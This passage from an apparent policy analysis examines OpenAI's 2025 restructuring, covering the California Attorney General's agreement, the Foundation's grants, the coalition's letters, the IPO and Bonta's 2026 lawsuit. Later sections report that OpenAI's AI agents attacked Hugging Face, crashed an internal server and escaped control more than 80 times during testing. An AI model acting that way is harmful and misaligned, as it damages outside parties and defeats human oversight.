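The evidence for California is weaker. 80,000 Hours' *OpenAI*, a summary of an interview with Tyler Whitmer, one of the lawyers behind Not For Private Gain, says that both attorneys general hired independent financial advisers to confirm that the deal was fair. The California Attorney General's agreement mentions Bonta's "advisors" in its opening recitals but does not name them or describe their work, so they could have been lawyers.

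Under paragraph 22 of the MOU, Bonta relied on the recapitalization being "fair or reasonable from a financial point of view" to the nonprofit, and under paragraph 28 he relied "solely" on information and representations that OpenAI had asserted to be true. Going by that wording, the assurance of fairness came from OpenAI. Bonta's advisers may have tested that assurance, and he may have seen Moelis's work, since the two offices coordinated their reviews, but the MOU mentions neither.

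Aguilar and Bracy are therefore wrong if they mean that no independent firm examined the deal, but they are right that none has publicly vouched for the price. No firm has been named as working for California.

Even a favorable finding from Moelis might not satisfy the coalition. A bank reviewing a deal for fairness normally asks whether the price falls within a reasonable range. If the range were $100 billion to $200 billion, a payment of $130 billion would pass, even though a tougher negotiator might have obtained $70 billion more. Such reviews usually rely heavily on the company's own forecasts, and the client can keep the result private. The coalition wants an independent valuation that puts a figure on the nonprofit's assets, so that Bonta can make sure the nonprofit gets what it is owed. If the valuation were published, outsiders could challenge its assumptions about the profit caps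 and the odds of extreme success.

Aguilar and Bracy warned investors that, without independent confirmation that the deal was fair, a court or regulator could require OpenAI to transfer more equity. At a valuation of $1.25 trillion, each additional percentage point of equity would be worth $12.5 billion, about 300 times what the nonprofit gave away in 2025.

### Selling shares and the missing payout rule

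Almost all of the Foundation's reported wealth is in OpenAI, so the coalition planned to press the Foundation to diversify, the Chronicle of Philanthropy reported. If OpenAI's value halved, the money available for charity would fall by nearly half.

Selling also has drawbacks. If the Foundation had sold its whole stake in October 2025, it would have missed the rise in OpenAI's valuation from $500 billion to $1.25 trillion and lost some protection for the directors it appoints. The PBC's shareholders can remove a limited number of directors by a two-thirds vote. While the Foundation holds 26%, reaching that threshold without it takes about 90% of the other shareholders' votes, assuming votes are proportional to shares. If the Foundation sold its whole stake, it would take only two-thirds. Gradual sales would reduce the financial risk while keeping some of this protection, and the Class N stock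 would still let the Foundation choose replacements for any directors removed.

Tax law does not force the Foundation to sell its OpenAI stock, because the Foundation still qualifies as a public charity. *Is OpenAI Foundation a Private Foundation?*, by the legal scholar Ellen Aprill, explains why. A private foundation and its insiders can generally hold no more than 20% of a company's voting stock between them, so if the Foundation were reclassified, it might have to diversify as the coalition wants.

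It would also trigger the 5% payout rule, which would require a payout of roughly $8.4 billion a year if applied to $167 billion. The MOU could have set its own spending rate, but paragraph 6 requires only that the Foundation carry out its charitable purpose.

### What the Foundation has pledged and spent

At the time of the deal, OpenAI announced that the Foundation would commit $25 billion to curing diseases and to technical work to make society more resilient to AI. It declined to give the Chronicle a timetable. The pledge would take 25 years to fulfill at $1 billion a year, or about three years if the Foundation paid out 5% of $167 billion annually.

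The Foundation's first grants after the recapitalization were very small compared with its $130 billion stake. In December 2025 it awarded $40.5 million to more than 200 nonprofits from its $50 million People-First AI Fund, up from $7.5 million in grants in 2024. Don Howard, who heads the James Irvine Foundation, a California grantmaker, called it "an embarrassingly small amount of money". The nonprofit had owned its new shares for less than two months, however, so the 2025 total is a poor guide to its long-term giving.

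PICO California's $450,000 grant was more than twice the average in that round. Its executive director, Joseph Tomás McKellar, told the Chronicle that the money came with no restrictions on advocacy beyond the standard ones for charities. He also wrote that the Foundation's giving "should only be the beginning," so the grant does not appear to have silenced PICO's criticism.

Spending grew substantially in 2026. The Foundation made its first full-time hires in March and said it planned to spend at least $1 billion over the next year, according to Not For Private Gain. Its later announcements included:

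- more than $125 million for open scientific datasets, which Mahajan and Trefethen (2026), in *Public Data for Health*, announced in September;
- a second $50 million community fund, for 163 nonprofits, in the OpenAI Foundation's *Supporting Communities* (2026);
- a $50 million partnership with the Rockefeller Foundation to help cities improve public services with AI.

IT之家 reported that by early December 2026 the Foundation had approved $1 billion in grant commitments over eight months and paid out several hundred million dollars. It had reached its March target in commitments, but not yet in payments. The commitments equal about 0.6% of its assets at the end of 2025, roughly an eighth of what a 5% rule would require. Howard's complaint about the first round no longer applies to the total, but the coalition's broader concern about unused wealth remains relevant.

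The purpose of the spending matters as well as the amount. Bracy called the Foundation "a glorified corporate social responsibility program", however much it spends. The 2026 community fund is some evidence against that, because recipients can use any company's AI tools or none. RAISE US, a national nonprofit that helps workers adapt to AI, fits Bracy's description better. Not For Private Gain pointed out that the OpenAI Foundation joined as a founding partner, while Amazon, Anthropic and Microsoft appeared to contribute from their businesses. If OpenAI's business would otherwise have paid, the Foundation's contribution saved the company's investors money.

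A much larger sum depends on OpenAI's proposal that AI companies give the federal government 5% equity stakes. OpenAI has not said whether its own contribution would come from new shares or existing ones, including the Foundation's. If it all came from the Foundation, the Foundation would lose shares worth about $62 billion at the November valuation, or about a fifth of its original stake.

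## Whether the agreement should be reopened, and what the coalition has asked for since

Bonta's promise not to object to the recapitalization came with conditions, and since May 2026 the coalition has urged him to revisit the deal. Under paragraph 22 of the California Attorney General's agreement, the promise holds only if OpenAI left out no facts material to his review and the company has not changed enough to make its information out of date. The nonprofit's board also had to approve the deal. In paragraph 28, Bonta said that he was relying solely on what OpenAI had given him and that he "reserves all rights and waives none".

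The condition about omitted facts gives Bonta the strongest grounds for reopening the agreement. He would need a fact that existed by 27 October 2025, that mattered to his review and that OpenAI kept from him. He may already have seen documents that are new to the public, since his office had been investigating for a year and a half, and the coalition cannot see his files. The condition about changes probably doesn't help. Bonta promised not to object to one transaction, which closed on 28 October, so the condition most naturally means that OpenAI had to keep its information current until then. If so, neither the later rise in OpenAI's valuation nor the attack on Hugging Face would count.

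The MOU has no clause on remedies, sets no penalty, and gives no procedure for reopening or reversing the deal. Under paragraph 27, neither side can end the agreement alone. If OpenAI did withhold a material fact, Bonta would be free to object, but the transaction closed more than a year ago, and he would have to use his general powers over charities to ask a court to act. A judge would probably hesitate to undo the whole recapitalization, because investors have since bought into the new company. An order giving the Foundation more shares or more independent directors would be less disruptive.

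Bonta can also go to court if OpenAI breaks one of its continuing commitments, such as the promise of an annual report. He could enforce that promise without proving anything about 2025, but winning would not by itself reopen the price or the makeup of the board. The MOU's recitals make his position "contingent upon the accuracy of" OpenAI's representations, so he could try to argue that a broken promise was an inaccurate representation. That would be difficult because a company can make a promise honestly and break it later.

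Aguilar and Bracy went further in July 2026, writing that Bonta's approval was explicitly conditional on the Foundation continuing to operate as a genuine nonprofit under California charitable trust law. The MOU commits the Foundation to its charitable purpose, but none of the conditions in paragraph 22 mentions California trust law.

### The letter of 6 May 2026

The coalition wrote to Bonta during the trial of *Musk v. Altman*, in which Musk accused OpenAI's leaders of betraying its charitable purpose. According to the press release that the Economic Security Project published, the letter raised three concerns from the trial evidence:

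- OpenAI's leaders had judged its governance structure by what they stood to gain, so its safeguards against self-dealing may be too weak.
- OpenAI may not have fully accounted for the nonprofit's assets, and may have diverted some of them to enrich investors.
- Altman's text messages with two Microsoft executives, Satya Nadella and Kevin Scott, raised the question of whether Microsoft had hand-picked OpenAI's board.

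The coalition asked for an independent, third-party valuation of the nonprofit's assets before OpenAI's initial public offering (IPO), with the nonprofit receiving whatever it was owed. It also asked Bonta to evaluate whether the Foundation's governance, and its record of complying with the MOU, protected the assets from conflicts of interest. As the release describes them, neither request would reverse the recapitalization or move the assets to other charities, as the April 2025 petition had demanded. Bonta could grant both without first showing that OpenAI had misled him, because supervising charities is part of his job.

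One member, Aguilar, suggested that OpenAI had misled Bonta, saying there was more and more evidence that it "withheld important facts" while it was seeking his approval. That would matter most under paragraph 22, but no such fact appears in the release. The Microsoft messages may show that Microsoft had opinions about who should sit on OpenAI's board, but that is not the same as choosing the directors, and Bonta may have read the messages before he signed. Bracy also complained about a criminal investigation in Florida, military work and the safety of chatbots for children. Those complaints bear on whether OpenAI serves its mission, but not on whether it gave Bonta accurate information in 2025.

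The jury rejected Musk's suit because he had filed it too late, so its verdict did not decide whether OpenAI's leaders had breached their duties or whether the nonprofit had received fair value. Bonta can still use the documents and sworn testimony from the trial as evidence. He was not a party to the case, and the deadline Musk missed would not automatically apply to him.

The coalition had good reason to want the valuation before the IPO. Once the public owns shares, any extra equity for the Foundation would come partly at the expense of people who had no part in the 2025 deal, and a court would be more reluctant to order it. The MOU may not give Bonta a chance to step in then either. Paragraph 19 requires notice before the Foundation consents to a change of control or a material weakening of the Class N stock, but a share sale that involves neither would not trigger it. Not For Private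 Gain has asked OpenAI to confirm that the Foundation's Class N powers and the safety committee's contractual rights will survive the offering.

### The letter to the Securities and Exchange Commission

The coalition also wrote to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which reviews companies' disclosures before they sell shares to the public. Aguilar and Bracy wrote that the letter urged the SEC to make OpenAI disclose each of its governance risks and the possible financial consequences for investors. In their article, they argued that the agency had a duty to "pause or condition" the offering until OpenAI did so.

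The main risk they described is that the Class N stock would let the Foundation keep choosing directors even after it had sold its own shares and no longer had a stake in the share price. Aguilar and Bracy added that the company's articles do not define the "safety and security decisions" the nonprofit has authority over, so investors cannot tell which products it might stop. Not For Private Gain wants the same definition published, but its concern is that the public should be able to tell how much the safety committee can stop.

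The SEC can hold up an offering while disclosures are incomplete, but it does not judge whether a company has treated a charity fairly, and it could not give the Foundation more shares. It can help the coalition by requiring disclosure. A company going public normally has to disclose its directors' dealings with the company and publish its important contracts, which could include the terms of the Foundation's warrant and of the safety committee's approval right. Aguilar and Bracy feared that the SEC was moving toward less disclosure, because its proposed rules would require less of it for higher-valued offerings.

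This approach could also backfire. The coalition wants a Foundation that will overrule the company, and it is warning investors that such a Foundation could cost them money. Investors who believe the warning may press OpenAI to weaken the Class N stock before they buy. The Foundation's board would have to agree, and most of its members are also directors of the company.

State attorneys general made a narrower request to the SEC in May 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *State Legal Leaders Seek SEC Probe of OpenAI’s Public Offering*. They wanted conflicts of interest, material relationships and executives' transactions made public, partly because their states' investment funds might buy the shares.

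OpenAI had filed its initial IPO paperwork by July, but the offering has been delayed. In September Altman said the company would not rush to go public (Estrada, 2026, *OpenAI’s IPO wait grows longer as AI safety fears mount*). By 1 December OpenAI had moved the expected date to the first half of 2027, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026). It was meanwhile seeking up to $20 billion at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. In September it had wanted $30 billion at a valuation of at least $1.4 trillion, but it lowered both figures because investors had shown less interest than it expected. Safety fears and weak demand probably did more to delay the IPO than the coalition's letter, but the delay gives Bonta more time to commission a valuation.

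### The October 2026 report card

In October 2026 the coalition graded OpenAI's first year under the deal in its *OpenAI Report Card*. The text uses "we wrote" when referring to the May letter to Bonta, which identifies the coalition as its author. The coalition found that OpenAI had met the minimum requirements on board governance "but not the intent". It was harsher on AI safety, concluding that OpenAI had removed safety from its mission and had since dismantled safety teams. The safety section contains several errors.

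The coalition wrote that the MOU requires the Foundation to properly staff and resource its Safety and Security Committee, but paragraph 13 puts that duty on the company, which must supply what the Foundation reasonably needs. Not For Private Gain rates this term "potentially noncompliant" because the nonprofit has no visible oversight staff. Showing a breach would require evidence that the Foundation asked for help and the company refused, and there is no public evidence of that.

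It seems more likely that the Foundation's board never asked. Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified in *Musk v. Altman* that the nonprofit is a "grantmaking organization" and the company is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety". If the other directors share this view, they see no reason to use the Foundation's right to oversight staff. The coalition could still argue that overseeing the company without staff falls short of the duty of care in paragraph 5, which would be a better argument than the one it made.

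The claim about the mission comes from OpenAI's annual tax return, a form on which US charities briefly describe their mission or most significant activities. *The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement* (Willison, 2026) traces OpenAI's answers from 2016 to 2024. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had changed the statement six times in nine filings and that the latest version did not mention safety.

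Willison pointed out that the wording has some legal weight because the tax authorities can use it to judge whether a charity is keeping to its mission. But rewording a tax return does not amend the mission, which is set out in the nonprofit's certificate of incorporation. Paragraph 3 of the MOU kept that mission in place, and paragraph 8 added the safety rule. Not For Private Gain found no public change to the mission since. So OpenAI changed what the coalition elsewhere calls its "mission-statement language", but not its legal mission.

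In its summary, the coalition says OpenAI lost four safety teams after the restructuring. Its fuller explanation lists Superalignment, AGI Readiness, Mission Alignment and Preparedness, and spreads their loss over roughly two years. OpenAI closed the first two in 2024, well before the deal. The loss of the Preparedness team shortly before the Hugging Face attack is still serious, though the MOU does not require OpenAI to keep any particular team.

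The coalition also wrote that the safety committee "technically exists on paper", but the delays Kolter described in court show that it has done more than exist on paper.

### How OpenAI has kept its safety and reporting promises

Not For Private Gain published its own term-by-term assessment in September 2026. The table uses its findings, with later events taken into account.

| Term of the MOU | What is publicly known | Assessment |
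|---|---|---|
| Mission unchanged (3) | No change to the legal mission | Kept |
| Only the mission counts on safety (8) | The rule is in the company's certificate; the Hugging Face attack raises doubts about practice | Unproven |
| Safety committee's approval right (9) | OpenAI has not published the contract, though it had to give Bonta a copy | Unclear |
| Power to halt releases (11) | Two formal requests for delay, with no reported pushback | Kept |
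| Reducing risks to teens and others (12) | New protections for minors, but lawsuits call them inadequate | Disputed |
| Resources for the Foundation (13) | No visible oversight staff and no known refusal | No breach shown |
| Annual public report (17) | None by September 2026, and no sign of one since | Apparently late |

The evidence on paragraph 8 is troubling but indirect. On 27 June, according to Not For Private Gain, OpenAI's responders linked suspicious activity by AI agents to a cybersecurity evaluation but advised that stopping it "was not required". The agents crashed an internal server on 4 July, and OpenAI resumed its cyber evaluations three days later. These look like decisions by employees, but paragraph 8 restricts what directors may consider. Proving a breach would probably require board or committee records showing that directors had weighed safety against money.

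The MOU also leaves OpenAI free to rewrite its safety policies. Its Preparedness Framework, which sets out when a model is safe to release, had not been updated since April 2025, so it did not mention the committee's power to stop a release. In May 2026, OpenAI added a narrower Frontier Governance Framework to comply with California and European rules. The new framework mostly covers models used outside the company, but the agents that attacked Hugging Face were running on experimental internal models. In August, OpenAI promised to update the Preparedness Framework.

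The missing annual report is the simplest apparent breach. Paragraph 17 sets no date for the first report, so OpenAI might argue that it has until the end of 2026. If "at least annually" means within a year of the deal, the report is more than a month late. Bonta would find this easier to prove than a failure of safety oversight, because he would not have to establish what the directors knew or why they acted.

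Not For Private Gain listed eight topics for the report, including when the safety committee had used its powers and how OpenAI had kept the committee informed of incidents. The group also wanted to know how OpenAI would honor its pledge to stop competing with, and start helping, a safety-conscious project that came close to building AGI first. That pledge is in OpenAI's Charter, the statement of principles that paragraph 4 requires the company to publish. Paragraph 17 requires only a public report that demonstrates progress toward the mission.

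### What Bonta has done

Since the summer of 2026, Bonta has taken strong action against OpenAI over AI incidents rather than charitable assets. Aguilar and Bracy wrote in July that his office, in response to a public records request, had confirmed an ongoing investigation into OpenAI, but they did not report its subject. Their article appeared the day after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, so the investigation was probably already under way and may have concerned something other than the attack.

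In September Bonta announced a formal investigation of the attack, and at the end of the month he served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena. The California Attorney General's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) describes the subject as incidents resulting from the operations of OpenAI and its AI models.

Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November in San Francisco Superior Court. In the announcement, *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (California Attorney General, 2026), he argued that the public should not have to pay to protect itself from OpenAI's "unsafe experiments". According to the complaint, OpenAI recently admitted to his office that it had lost control of its AI agents more than 80 times during testing. Bonta wants the court to make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones, according to *California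 sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026). OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the suit appeared to single out the company over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. He added that OpenAI had published detailed technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and engaged constructively with Bonta's office.

Bonta brought the case under California's unfair-competition and public-nuisance laws, not charitable-trust law. The complaint's opening allegations do not mention the MOU, and the official who signed it for Bonta is not among the lawyers on the complaint. The MOU could still come up in the case, because California's unfair-competition law lets a plaintiff rely on violations of other laws.

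The suit does overlap with the coalition's concerns in two places. It names the Foundation as a defendant, so a court order could apply to the Foundation as well as the company. He also accused OpenAI of answering his subpoenas with public material, blog posts and a few dozen redacted communications. OpenAI agreed in paragraph 18 of the MOU to give his office timely information about its operations, so if the accusation is true, OpenAI may have broken that promise as well.

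In October 2025, California Attorney General Bonta announced that the concessions in the MOU would ensure that "safety will be prioritized". Thirteen months later, he was asking a court to impose safeguards that the MOU had not secured. The lawsuit supports the coalition's view that the agreement was too weak, but it would not provide the valuation or governance review the coalition requested in May. Bonta does not appear to have announced either one, and the coalition does not appear to have responded publicly to the lawsuit.
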